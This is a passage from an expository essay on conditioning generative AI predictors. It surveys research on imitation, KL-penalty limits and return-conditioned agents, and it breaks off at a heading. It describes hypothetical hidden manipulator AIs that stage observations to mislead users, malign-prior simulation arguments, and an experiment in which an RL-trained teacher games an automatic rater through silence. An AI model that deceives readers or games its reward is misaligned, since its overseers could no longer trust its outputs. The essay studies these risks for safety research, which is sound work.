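Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and it also occurs in repeated decisions. They simulated an expert playing a game with five options, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Two kinds of imitator each played three games of twenty rounds without knowing which option was best. Imitators that treated their own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong option in two of their three games.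 Imitators that treated those choices as interventions chose the best option in at least four of the last five rounds of every game. Six games are only a toy illustration, but the mathematics behind it is general.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same mistake in a language model. A model is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". That answer becomes part of the text the model is continuing. People who name a paper's author have usually looked at the paper, so the model treats the name as fact in what it writes next. A single unlucky token has moved the prediction into a world where Maxwell is the author. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the model's account of how people write is already correct.

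A prompt is also an intervention, since the user typed it for reasons unrelated to what it describes. A predictor that recognized the text as a prompt would learn nothing about the world from a headline about a breakthrough, just as nobody learns about the weather from a barometer whose needle they have moved themselves. A condition is useful only if the predictor treats the intervention as if it were an observation.

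Users don't want pure conditioning either. The philosopher David Lewis analysed statements about what would have happened as statements about the nearest possible worlds, those most like ours in which the supposition is true. A well-known pair of sentences shows how this differs from conditioning. Most people accept that if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but far fewer accept that if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have. To judge the first sentence, we keep the evidence that somebody shot Kennedy and look for another explanation. To judge the second, we keep the world as it was until just before the shot, change Oswald's act, and consider what would have followed.

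A user who asks for ten more years of human research usually wants the predictor to suppose a world roughly like ours, with a modest change that gives researchers those ten years, and then predict what they would write. Conditioning instead gives the most probable explanation of the documents the user supplied, which may involve a very different world. Supposing and conditioning agree when the nearest world that fits the documents is also the most probable one, so a condition is faithful to the extent that the two give the same result. Ortega and colleagues similarly point out that conditioning and intervening give nearly the same predictions when the observations reveal nearly everything relevant about the hidden facts.

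Developers can't simply switch to intervention, because computing an intervention's effect requires knowing which things cause which, and this generally can't be learned from records of behaviour alone. Ortega and colleagues propose training imitators with an expert who watches the model act and shows, at each step, what they would have done in its place. The expert must know the hidden facts and be available during training. Ortega and colleagues know of no general way to train such imitators from recorded demonstrations alone, and nobody can record demonstrations from a world that never existed.

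Conditioning on success causes another problem, even when the predicted world is otherwise the intended one. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an act, so a system that conditions on reaching its goal wrongly infers that its circumstances are better than they are. Suppose a user asks for a report of a cheap battery that works. The predictor will give more weight to worlds where the chemistry is favourable, so the report may recommend a compound that works in those worlds but not in ours. Mathematical results are safer in this respect because a valid proof holds in every world and someone can check it.

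Douglas and colleagues describe a related effect on the predicted author's skill. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose at random. A random player starts with a diamond and wins with probability ½ × ¼ = ⅛, and starts with a heart and wins with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. Conditioned on winning, the predictor also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, because it chooses the first card as though a random player would choose the rest. It would win every game if it started with a diamond, since it would then choose two more.

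In research, the condition "the project succeeded" therefore favours steps that can still lead to success when ordinary researchers do the rest of the work. It tends to exclude ambitious plans that succeed only if every later step is also good. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a predictor on its own successful attempts removes this effect. In the card game, retraining raises the chance of starting with a diamond from a third to a half and then to two-thirds. This makes the predictor more capable, but it also moves it away from human behaviour and fills its training data with AI-written text.

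### Staying close to an imitator of trustworthy people

Developers might hope to avoid most of these problems with the KL penalty described earlier, which is meant to keep a model close to what trustworthy people do by holding it near its pre-trained version. (For comparison, conditioning on an event of probability p moves a model exactly log₂(1/p) bits from its original distribution.) *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty gives much weaker assurance than it seems to, because the pre-trained model only approximates the people it learned from.

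Suppose trusted people never take a certain action. An imitator trained on many observations of them might still give the action a probability of one in a thousand, because the observations can't rule it out. It would be an excellent imitator by the usual measure of how well a model predicts data. A trained system that matches the imitator's probabilities is at zero distance from the imitator but infinite distance from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never would.

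The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour. A program that is n bits long starts with a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations get more weight. (This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly.) The imitator watches trusted people act for as long as the developers like. Then an agent takes over, which tries to maximise a reward while staying close to the imitator. Let E be an event that has never happened before. For any level of reward v below the best achievable, there is a way of acting after E that beats v and whose total distance from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is at most

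K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function, and ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The small constant d accounts for some standard code.

For any program that predicts the trusted people well, there is a second program that behaves identically until E happens and pursues the reward from then on. The second program is longer only by the code needed to recognise E and maximise the reward. This extra length, Δ, is the sum above, so the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Because E has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions, and past data cannot have separated them. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give a weight of at least 2^−Δ to the hypothesis that people will now pursue the reward above all else. This is true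 even if no human would ever behave that way, because the behaviour adds only Δ bits to the program.

More training data hardly helps. It improves the imitator in familiar situations, but the penalty depends on how simple the next unprecedented event is. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to a person's life, in which simple things happen for the first time quite often in the second month and still occasionally decades later.

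The earlier bound on harm is reassuring only if the base distribution is extremely safe. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect that it won't be in unfamiliar situations, because a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviour that it has never had a chance to observe. They note that such behaviour is fairly unlikely to appear in direct samples from the imitator, but becomes a problem when an optimiser searches for it. Imposing a very improbable condition falls somewhere between these two cases, since it also raises the probability of whatever best explains the condition.

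Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model released in 2023. The model played a student in a conversation, and a second copy, trained with reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher earned more reward the more positive an automatic rater judged the student's replies to be. It had a fixed budget for moving away from the original model, either 14 or 29 bits for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rater scored each empty reply as neutral, which was worth half a point. Most of the movement away from the original model came at the start, and once the silence was established, continuing it used almost none of the budget. The smaller budget produced the same behaviour less reliably.

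A budget of 14 bits corresponds to selecting about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If so, the trained teacher was further from real human behaviour than from the model of it, as the theory predicts. GPT-3.5, which they used as a judge, rated the original model's teacher above the trained ones in about 85% to 89% of comparisons. These results come from only a handful of training runs, and the silent teacher was annoying rather than dangerous. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's assumption that the behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since silence is simple for other reasons.

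The theorem has substantial assumptions and limits. It concerns an idealised imitator, and real networks may not favour short programs in the same way. It shows that a policy can gain reward while staying close to the imitator, but not that training would find such a policy. It limits the total distance over a lifetime, so a developer who sets a tight enough total limit is safe from this particular argument. The term K(v × ξ) is hard to interpret and might not be small, though v can be made simpler by giving up some reward. The result matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward is bad, which Cohen and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier work. Even so, the central step of the proof needs little more than an open-minded imitator and a situation it has not seen before.

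In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' abstract, one reader questioned whether imitation is the weak point. They argued that if a system can infer from past rewards what would earn a reward in a new situation, it can probably also infer what normal behaviour would be. Another replied that rewards extend further than behaviour, since people would gladly reward a system for curing malaria even if it took steps no person would think of. This reply seems right, and it describes the same tradeoff, because the most valuable results are those for which human behaviour gives the least guidance. A third reader likened the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier with changes too small for people to notice, and suggested checking that outputs look normal in summary as well as token by token. That might catch a silent teacher, but nobody in the discussion had tested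 it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which keeps every explanation of human behaviour that is still reasonably credible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true explanation is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would. A system that stays close to the imitator is then guaranteed to be at least as close to those people. The probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator stops and requests help from a person. These requests become rarer over time, and earlier work by Cohen and others bounds the rate. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. It would also request help most often in unfamiliar situations, where its explanations differ most, and many of the conditions that users would find valuable are unfamiliar.

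## How an improbable condition makes a hidden AI the better explanation

The proposal's developers worry most about a rival explanation in which the observations the user specified were arranged by a *manipulator*, a hypothetical misaligned AI hidden in the predicted world. For example, a user might supply news reports of a worldwide alignment project and ask for its findings after ten years. If the predictor infers that a manipulator planted the reports, it will write whatever it predicts a manipulator would want readers to see. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* contains a short calculation of when a manipulator is the better explanation, and most objections to the calculation concern its assumptions.

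### The odds of a manipulator

The *baseline probability* is the predictor's belief, before the user applies any condition, that a manipulator already exists. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the condition = odds before the condition × s / x

As before, x is the condition's natural probability. The new quantity, s, is the chance that a manipulator, if there is one, would produce exactly this condition. Lucassen and Hubinger set s to about 1, on the assumption that a manipulator would know what users were going to ask for and could make the world match it. With s = 1 and an invented baseline of one in 1,000, the formula gives:

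| Natural probability x | Bits | Odds of a manipulator | Probability of a manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

As with the two-headed coin, manipulative AIs are rare, but one would always produce the specified condition. If the condition is improbable enough without a manipulator, a manipulator becomes the more likely explanation. With the generous figures used earlier, conditioning on Jermyn's two-thousand-year research programme would make a manipulator about fifty million times more likely than an honest history.

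The predictor only has to assign some probability to a manipulator existing; its training data need not include anything a manipulator wrote. With s = 1, every uncertain condition raises the odds of a manipulator, because x is less than 1. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predictors can be expected to start predicting malign superintelligences before anyone has built one.

The calculation compares a manipulator with everything else that might explain the condition, including novelists and hoaxers. Each review or signature that a user adds to rule out hoaxers lowers x, but leaves s unchanged if a manipulator can fake it. Details added to rule out fiction therefore also make a manipulator more likely.

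### How improbable is too improbable

When x is about equal to the baseline probability, the output is as likely as not to come from a manipulator. Hubinger and colleagues treat the baseline as a lower limit on x, because they expect a less probable condition to produce a manipulator's output. If s is less than 1, the limit falls in proportion. With s = 1/10 and a baseline of one in 1,000, for example, the limit is one in 10,000.

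Few people would accept an even chance that the research is hostile rather than human, so a cautious user must stay well above the floor. To keep the risk at 1% with s = 1, x has to be about 100 times the baseline. The condition can then be at most about 13 bits improbable if the baseline is one in a million, and about 3 bits if it is one in 1,000. If the baseline is one in 100, the user can't add any improbable condition, because the risk is already 1% without one.

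The method therefore depends on the probability the predictor assigns to a hidden AI, which the user may not know. Hubinger and colleagues think this probability could be quite high by the time anyone has built a powerful enough predictor, if only because the predictor would be uncertain about what other AI laboratories were doing. Lucassen and Hubinger left open how to measure it safely.

How much risk is worth taking depends on the alternatives. Assume, generously, that a prediction always succeeds when no manipulator is behind it. With s = 1, the odds of success by prediction are then x divided by the baseline odds of a manipulator. Prediction is the better choice only if these odds are higher than the odds of success by other means, which gives the rule

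x > (baseline odds of a manipulator) × (odds of success by other means)

With a baseline of one in 1,000 and an alternative that works half the time, x must exceed about one in 1,000. If the alternative works only one time in ten, its odds are 1 to 9, and x can go as low as one in 9,000. If it works nine times in ten, x must exceed about one in 110. Users whose alternatives are less likely to work can therefore rationally assume less likely conditions.

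Lucassen and Hubinger offer this as an outer limit that nobody should need to approach. At that limit, the user gives up so many possible futures that even certain success in the rest only breaks even, and a small error in the estimate of x makes the choice a bad one. They also consider stopping and letting events take their course. Users who have read several predictions have to assume that no manipulator wrote any of them, since otherwise they have already lost. Each prediction that seems to have helped therefore improves the user's prospects if they stop, and a user who follows the rule eventually does.

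### Predicting a plan or carrying it out

Many useful conditions say that some plan worked, for example that governments agreed to a treaty and researchers then finished a textbook. The user could also try the plan in reality. Let n be the predictor's prior probability that the predicted world is natural, meaning free of manipulators, and (in this comparison only) let c be the plan's chance of success. Carrying out the plan succeeds with probability c. Predicting it succeeds if the predicted world is natural after all, which by Bayes' rule has probability

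nc / (nc + 1 − n)

The two are equal when n / (nc + 1 − n) = 1, which rearranges to

n = 1 / (2 − c)

Predicting is better than trying the plan when n, the baseline chance that there is no manipulator, is above 1 / (2 − c), where c is the plan's chance of success. That threshold is about one half when c is close to zero, two-thirds when c is 50%, and 0.91 when c is 90%. For very unlikely plans, predicting multiplies the chance of success by roughly n / (1 − n). For example, if the baseline chance of a manipulator is one in 1,000, a plan with one chance in 10,000 would succeed about 9% of the time when predicted, which is about 900 times more often than when tried. The other 91% of the time, the output would come from a manipulator.

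That result depends on treating all failures alike. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that a manipulated output is fatal, and failure would also be fatal for the real plans they worry about most, such as an attempt to build a safe superhuman AI. But many plans would do no harm if they failed. If governments refuse to sign a treaty, its supporters can try something else the next year, so carrying out such a plan is a better choice than the formula implies.

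The two kinds of plan also differ in what they need to achieve. A predicted plan only has to get a solution written down, even if it leaves the predicted world unable to use it. But the user can take only text from that world, so a plan that mainly produces a good law or a generation of trained researchers is worth little as a prediction unless someone there writes a manual.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* also asks whether users should split plans up. Its example has an easy step with a 0.9 chance of success and a hard step with a 0.1 chance. When n = 0.9, the chances of overall success are:

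| Approach | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Predict both steps together | 0.45 |
| Carry out the easy step, predict the hard one | 0.43 |
| Predict each step separately | 0.42 |
| Carry out both steps | 0.09 |
| Predict the easy step, carry out the hard one | 0.09 |

For instance, predicting both together gives 0.9 × 0.09 / (0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1) ≈ 0.45. Lucassen and Hubinger found it slightly strange that asking for the whole solution always beats asking for part of it and doing the rest oneself. This happens because predicting any step carries the baseline risk, and adding another step to the same request lowers the chance of success less than carrying out that step oneself.

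Separate predictions are better when both steps are hard. If each step has a 0.1 chance of success, predicting them together succeeds 8% of the time and predicting them separately succeeds 22% of the time, because a single world in which both steps succeed is so improbable. In general, separate predictions are better when n is greater than 1 / (2 − the sum of the two chances). They are never better when the chances add up to 1 or more, as in the table. This assumes that the steps are independent and that one prediction can go wrong without the other.

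A shortage of time can justify large risks. In another example, the current alignment plan will take 35 years on average and powerful AI will arrive in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years, so the plan finishes first only about 8% of the time. If predictions saved ten years of work, that chance would rise to 50%, and using them would be worthwhile at any risk of manipulation below about 84%.

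More generally, Lucassen and Hubinger advise moving risk from large dangers to small ones. If people face two independent dangers with risks of 50% and zero, their chance of surviving both is 50%. Moving ten percentage points of risk from the first to the second raises it to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Nobody was using predictors this way in 2022, so the risk from manipulated predictions was close to zero, and there was room to accept some. They thought predicting was probably better at the time than carrying out plans, unless someone had a really good plan or the training data was recent enough to push n below one half. Training data has since become much more recent, so the second exception may matter more now.

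### Why a manipulator would bother

A manipulator that controls its own world has no obvious reason to fake research for readers in another, but Lucassen and Hubinger suggest several possible motives. It might suspect that it exists only inside a prediction, in which case its text is its only way to affect the real world. It might practice evidential cooperation in large worlds, helping similar agents elsewhere because its own choice to help is evidence that they will help it. Or it might reason as in the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent gives up money because a policy of doing so would have benefited it if events had gone differently.

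These motives are speculative, but an AI in charge of many galaxies could act on them by keeping up a thousand years of sham alignment research with a small fraction of its resources. Hubinger and colleagues add that the AI would only need to publish some work that misleads readers in our world. They accept that not every malign superintelligence would care to do this, but they think the danger exists as long as some would and the predictor's model of the world reflects that.

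A fair calculation should still count only the hidden AIs that would stage observations for outside readers, because an AI that hides for other reasons has no particular tendency to produce the user's condition. If the predictor assigns a 1% probability to a hidden AI, and a one in ten chance that such an AI would stage observations, the relevant baseline is one in 1,000. How probable the predictor rates the motives for staging observations matters more than whether those motives make sense, and its training data presumably includes the forum posts that describe them.

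The assumption that one manipulated output means immediate defeat is least convincing for a weak predictor, which can only guess at what a superintelligence would write. Hubinger and colleagues agree that the guess would not be exactly right, but think it could still be quite dangerous. With a mediocre predictor, the more likely result is a paper with a flaw that a careful reader might find. The assumption becomes more plausible as predictors improve, and the proposal needs very good ones.

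### Guessing the condition

In a later comment on the post, Jermyn noted how much depends on s being close to 1. If a manipulator has to guess what the user will ask for, and guesses right with a small probability p, the odds of a manipulator change by a factor of p/x, which could easily be less than 1. In that case the condition would be evidence against a manipulator.

He also thought that users could make guessing harder. They might pick at random from ten strategies that work about equally well, so that a manipulator that knew the whole list would still guess right at most one time in ten. Or, if any of a thousand weather patterns would push politics in the predicted world in a helpful direction, they could pick one of those at random.

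Lucassen replied with an example. If a helpful event has a natural probability of 1/4, a user who conditions on it gets the benefit but multiplies the odds of a manipulator by four. If the user instead chooses one of four such events at random and conditions on that, a manipulator has a 1/4 chance of having staged the right one. This equals the natural probability, so the odds do not change, and the user seems to get the benefit without added risk. But the manipulator's chance is limited to 1/4 only if the events are mutually exclusive. Four mutually exclusive events with a probability of 1/4 each cover every possibility, so one of them was going to happen anyway, and the user would have had the benefit without any condition.

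If each of the four events has a probability of only 1/8, choosing one at random to condition on multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by (1/4) / (1/8) = 2. Conditioning on the statement that one of the four happens, which has a probability of 1/2, also multiplies them by 2. For any number k of mutually exclusive events with probability x each, both methods multiply the odds by 1/(kx). If the events can happen together, randomising doesn't help, because a manipulator could stage all of them.

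Jermyn accepted this and concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that serves their purpose. Lucassen agreed, but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising, because more complicated cases might still avoid the tradeoff. Lucassen's reply shows that randomising over a list doesn't help if a manipulator knows the list. It doesn't settle Jermyn's original point, which was about whether a manipulator would know it.

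There is also reason to doubt that s could be exactly 1 for a real prompt. Most of a prompt's bits specify its exact wording, so if a manipulator knew the wording in advance, it would be by far the best explanation of even the most harmless request. The calculation gives sensible answers only if a manipulator can foresee roughly what the user will ask for but can't guess the words any better than anyone else. The small factor for the wording then appears in both s and x and cancels out. The remaining question is how much of a request's substance a manipulator could foresee, and nobody has a good estimate.

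A manipulator can't influence some events, such as which number a truly random quantum device produces. It can't make a particular result more likely, so s equals x and the odds stay the same. Hubinger and colleagues consider using such numbers in a related problem, but users can only give the predictor a report of the number. The predictor might think that a hidden AI had broken into the device or falsified the report.

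### Milder explanations

The natural probability, x, covers every way the condition could come true without a manipulator, including ways the user never thought of. Hubinger and colleagues point out in a footnote that this could limit how improbable a condition gets. A predictor that sees extraordinary alignment research dated today may infer that the field began sooner or attracted more people. If it gives that alternative history, together with the research, a probability of one in 10,000, then x is at least that high, even if the field as it actually is seems to have no hope of producing the research.

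Whether this is enough depends on the baseline. With s = 1, a manipulator is still ten times more likely than the alternative history if the baseline is one in 1,000, but the risk is only 1% if the baseline is one in a million. The limit also applies only if the user lets the predictor change the history. A condition that requires the field's actual past, or contradicts the predictor's existing information about it, rules out the alternative history and leaves a manipulator as the explanation.

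### Long periods and many samples

So far the manipulator has existed from the start, but one could also arise during the predicted events. Lucassen and Hubinger give the example of a user who applies very weak conditions and asks for a thousand years of history. Someone in the predicted world would probably build a misaligned AI in that time, whereas asking for ten years might be fine.

Suppose the predictor gives a 2% chance per year to the appearance of a manipulator, on top of a baseline of one in 1,000. The total is about 10% after five years, 18% after ten and 64% after fifty. An improbable condition raises the risk further. An observation five years ahead with a natural probability of one in ten would carry a risk of about 52%, instead of the 1% in the first table, provided the AI appears early enough to stage it. Hubinger and colleagues argue in general terms that the further ahead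 the prediction, the less improbable the condition has to be before the predictor treats a deceptive AI as the better explanation.

Predicting a shorter period reduces this risk but can increase the other one. A complete solution to alignment is much less likely to appear within one year than within twenty, so a user who shortens the period without asking for less lowers x. Lucassen and Hubinger recommend dividing long tasks so that each prediction covers as much work as possible before the chance of a new AI becomes serious.

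Hubinger and colleagues conclude from this that a predictor used in this way succeeds only when things were going to go well anyway. If misaligned AI is unlikely to appear in the coming years, predicting those years is fairly safe, but the world was already fairly safe. If misaligned AI is likely, predictions of those years will often include it. To reduce the overall danger, users have to condition on something that makes the predicted world safer than the real one, which again lowers x.

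Drawing many samples also adds to the risk. If each sample has a one in 1,000 chance of coming from a world with a manipulator, even without any condition, a thousand independent samples have a 63% chance of including at least one from such a world. If one such sample is enough for disaster, repeated sampling, the easiest way to get useful work from likely conditions, is less safe than it looks.

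The samples may not be independent from the user's point of view, however. The predictor may be certain about whether a manipulator exists, while the user is unsure which answer it has reached. If the user thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor is certain a manipulator exists, and a 99% chance that it is certain none does, then a thousand samples carry the same 1% risk as one. Lucassen and Hubinger consider this correlation very helpful, but note that a manipulator could undermine it by keeping all trace of itself off the internet. That could leave the predictor uncertain, which would spread the failures across the samples.

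### A predictor that doubts its own data

Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the predictor never considers that the world might be a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues drop this assumption and find another floor. The operators of a simulation would take the manipulator's role, so the same formula applies, except that the predictor's prior probability that its data come from a simulation replaces the baseline probability. If that prior is one in 100, the floor is ten times higher than in the first table, however sure the predictor is that no hidden AI exists on Earth.

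A user may be able to choose a time or a world in which a hidden AI is less likely, but Hubinger and colleagues see no similar way to make a simulation less likely. They hope that training will favour predictors that never represent the possibility that their data comes from a simulation, since it doesn't help to predict the next word. But a predictor that searches very broadly for explanations of its data would end up including simulations among them. A predictor might also consider the possibility and refuse to act on it, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail, but it would then be more like an agent with a policy than a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any choice of conditions solves the problem, and think that being confident in a predictor will probably require tools for inspecting what it has learned.

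An older argument lies behind this concern, and the commenter under *Conditioning Generative Models* who suspected that a deceptive AI might be staging improbable histories was relying on it. Unlikely scenarios made the commenter nervous "because the solomonoff prior is malign", but also for a more general reason. The predictor isn't certain what the present is like, so if a future is very unlikely to follow from the world we think we live in, most of its probability will come from other versions of the past. Some of these are harmless, such as one in which a new religion forbids simulations but still studies alignment. The commenter wouldn't have been surprised if nearly all of them were dangerous, and wanted to predict only worlds that were reasonably probable given the state of things today.

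Jermyn replied that the Solomonoff prior was not relevant. That prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions, whereas a language model's expectations come from an enormous amount of data about what tends to happen. He asked why a staged history should be more likely than one in which people just happened to do something strange. Under the odds calculation published later in 2022, which does not use description length, the staged history is more likely when x is smaller than the baseline multiplied by s.

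Paul Christiano first made the argument about the prior in 2016. Some of the short programs that Solomonoff induction favours describe entire universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of those. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), such beings may have preferences about our universe. They could run simulations that match a predictor's data exactly up to an important decision and then depart from it. Programs like theirs would fit all the data so far, and their weight would give the beings some influence over the prediction.

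*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains how a universe containing a simulation of ours might, surprisingly, have a description nearly as short as that of our own universe. A program that predicts a camera's data has to specify the laws of physics and the camera's location in the universe. The location takes many bits to specify, because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that its data come from a device on an inhabited planet rather than from the inside of a star. Simulators would only copy places where somebody makes important decisions, so describing their universe already supplies much of the information about the camera's location. This may offset the extra bits needed to describe their universe.

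Wyeth, who previously rejected the argument, now thinks it contains no obvious logical error but lists many things it requires. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have vast computing power, and they may also need to coordinate with rival simulators. Our universe must be computable, and we must be able to work out something about what the simulators want. The hypothesis also becomes less likely the longer nobody interferes. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

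David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that Solomonoff induction is not essential to the argument. In his story, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent predictor whether its president will be happier in ten years if it fights a war with some aliens or if it gives in to their demands. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But the predictor reasons that simulating such moments takes few resources, so simulated ones probably far outnumber real ones. It judges that most civilisations able to run these simulations have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. Those civilisations would show it a satisfied president if it recommended giving in and an unhappy one if it recommended war. It therefore predicts that giving in will make the president happier, and humanity gives up territory for no good reason.

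Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability. Even if most copies of the decision take place in simulations, far more depends on the real one, so people should weigh each case by what is at stake in it. A pure predictor doesn't do this, because its task is only to predict what it will observe. He also admits that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the medium term.

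Limits on computing power give some protection against the original argument. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter preferred a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Another replied that such a limit would usually exclude our own universe too, because it takes so much computation to run. A real neural network can't run a universe full of simulators while it chooses the next word, but Matolcsi's predictor only has to find the general idea of a simulation plausible, as some philosophers do without running such a universe.

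The case for the manipulator floor is less exotic than the case for the malign prior, which involves other universes. It requires only that the predictor assign some probability to somebody on Earth having built a dangerous AI without anyone noticing. Even a reader who dismisses the malign prior entirely still has to ask how high that probability is.

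## What experiments show about asking for more and assuming the unlikely

No experiment relevant to the tradeoff directly tests the idea of a manipulator. A direct test would need a predictor capable enough to treat a hidden AI as a serious explanation, and a way to find out which explanation it had inferred. Researchers have studied simpler cases, in which they ask a model either for better results than its training data contain or to work under a rare or false assumption.

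### Asking an agent for a high score

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier attempts at a task and can't try anything new. The total reward of an attempt is called its return. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this into a prediction problem. They trained a transformer on sequences that listed, for each step, the reward still to come, the situation and the action taken. To use the model, they specified the return they wanted, had the model predict the matching action, subtracted any reward the action earned from that return, and repeated. The requested return is a condition whose probability is easy to measure by counting how often it occurs in the data.

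One test used a small grid world with three rooms. The agent got a reward for reaching a door in the last room, but only if it had picked up a key in the first. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time, so success had about 5 bits of improbability. When asked for success, a model trained on 10,000 random attempts succeeded 94.6% of the time, and one trained on 1,000 attempts succeeded 71.8% of the time. A model that imitated all 10,000 attempts without a condition succeeded 1.6% of the time.

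On video games and simulated robots, the returns the agent achieved closely followed the returns requested. In the game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues could request more than the best score in the data, which they took as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. The data for that game were poor, however. The agent scored 2.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100, so there was plenty of room above the best example.

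A simpler method, which imitates only the best attempts and ignores the rest, did about as well as the conditioned model on the simulated robots, where data were plentiful. Imitating the top 10% of attempts scored 56.7 on average, and the conditioned model scored 56.1. The conditioned model seems to have done little more there than select from the data. It did much better than the simpler method on most of the video games, where data were scarce, because it could also learn from attempts unlike the one requested.

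Chance plays little part in these tasks. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows what happens when it matters. In the paper's simplest example, an agent has three actions, which appear equally often in the data. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time, but its average return is -2.5. The third never returns exactly 1. Two-thirds of the attempts that returned 1 used the safe action, and the rest were lucky gambles. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, so it gambles a third of the time and loses 0.17 on average, when it could have earned 1 every time. More data of the same kind doesn't help here either.

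The report of a cheap battery that works only if the chemistry is favourable has the same problem. Paster and colleagues prove that an agent can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if the outcome doesn't depend on chance events outside its control. To avoid this problem, they sort past attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group reveals nothing about its luck. The user then asks for a group's average return instead of the return of a single attempt. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised scores from −0.02 to 1.00 on the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an opponent who plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, over three training runs each. In a request for research, the nearest equivalent would be to assume a team whose projects usually succeed and leave open whether this one does.

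Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, relate the damage from luck to how rare the requested return is. Suppose an attempt has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and α the probability of the requested return in the data. With unlimited data, the average return falls short of the requested one by at most

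ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here α plays the role that natural probability plays for a predictor. For a task with ten steps and a one in 10,000 chance of a surprise at each, the shortfall is at most 0.12 if one attempt in ten reached the requested return. If one in 1,000 did, the bound is just over 10, which is more than the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

The worst cases do occur, and a user who asks for slightly too much can lose almost all of the reward. In one example, one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the other gives 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise. An agent asked for 0.99 gets 0.99, but an agent asked for 1 always chooses the second action and gets 0.01 on average. These figures illustrate a general formula.

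When nothing depends on chance, ε is zero and the bound is no worse for rare requests, but the agent still has to learn from a finite record. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task without randomness where the agent makes the right first move only if asked for a return that almost no attempt in the data achieved. For a task with H steps, the number of attempts it needs grows as 10 to the power H/2, which is ten billion for twenty steps. Older reinforcement learning methods avoid this by estimating the value of each step separately. They can also join the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another, which agents conditioned on returns generally can't do.

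### Where a higher threshold starts to do harm

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) explains how much an agent gains by imitating its own successes. In a given situation, each possible action has some probability of eventual success. To first order, the relative improvement from conditioning on success equals the variance of these probabilities divided by the square of their average. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent chooses equally often between them, conditioning raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. The gain in the grid world was so large because success there depends on whether the agent picks up the key.

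Conditioning on true success can't make the agent worse on average. When it fails, it hardly changes anything. This guarantee doesn't hold if the user conditions on a stand-in for success, such as a score above some threshold.

Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 options. One reliably returns about 0.9. The other 99 return 0.5 on average, but usually either very little or nearly 1. Conditioning on a higher return helps at first, because the reliable option exceeds the threshold more often than the others do. It returns more than 0.9 in 58% of cases, compared with about 20% for a typical volatile option. But it returns more than 0.99 in only 1.5% of cases, compared with about 6% for a typical volatile option. An agent conditioned on a return above 0.99 therefore chooses the reliable option less often than an agent choosing at random. Such a return is only about 4 bits improbable,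 which is less improbable than success in the grid world, where conditioning worked very well.

The example is artificial. Russo's results are mathematical and leave out the errors of real training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that training does not constrain how a model responds to a request for a return far above any in the data.

### Chess models that outplay their training games

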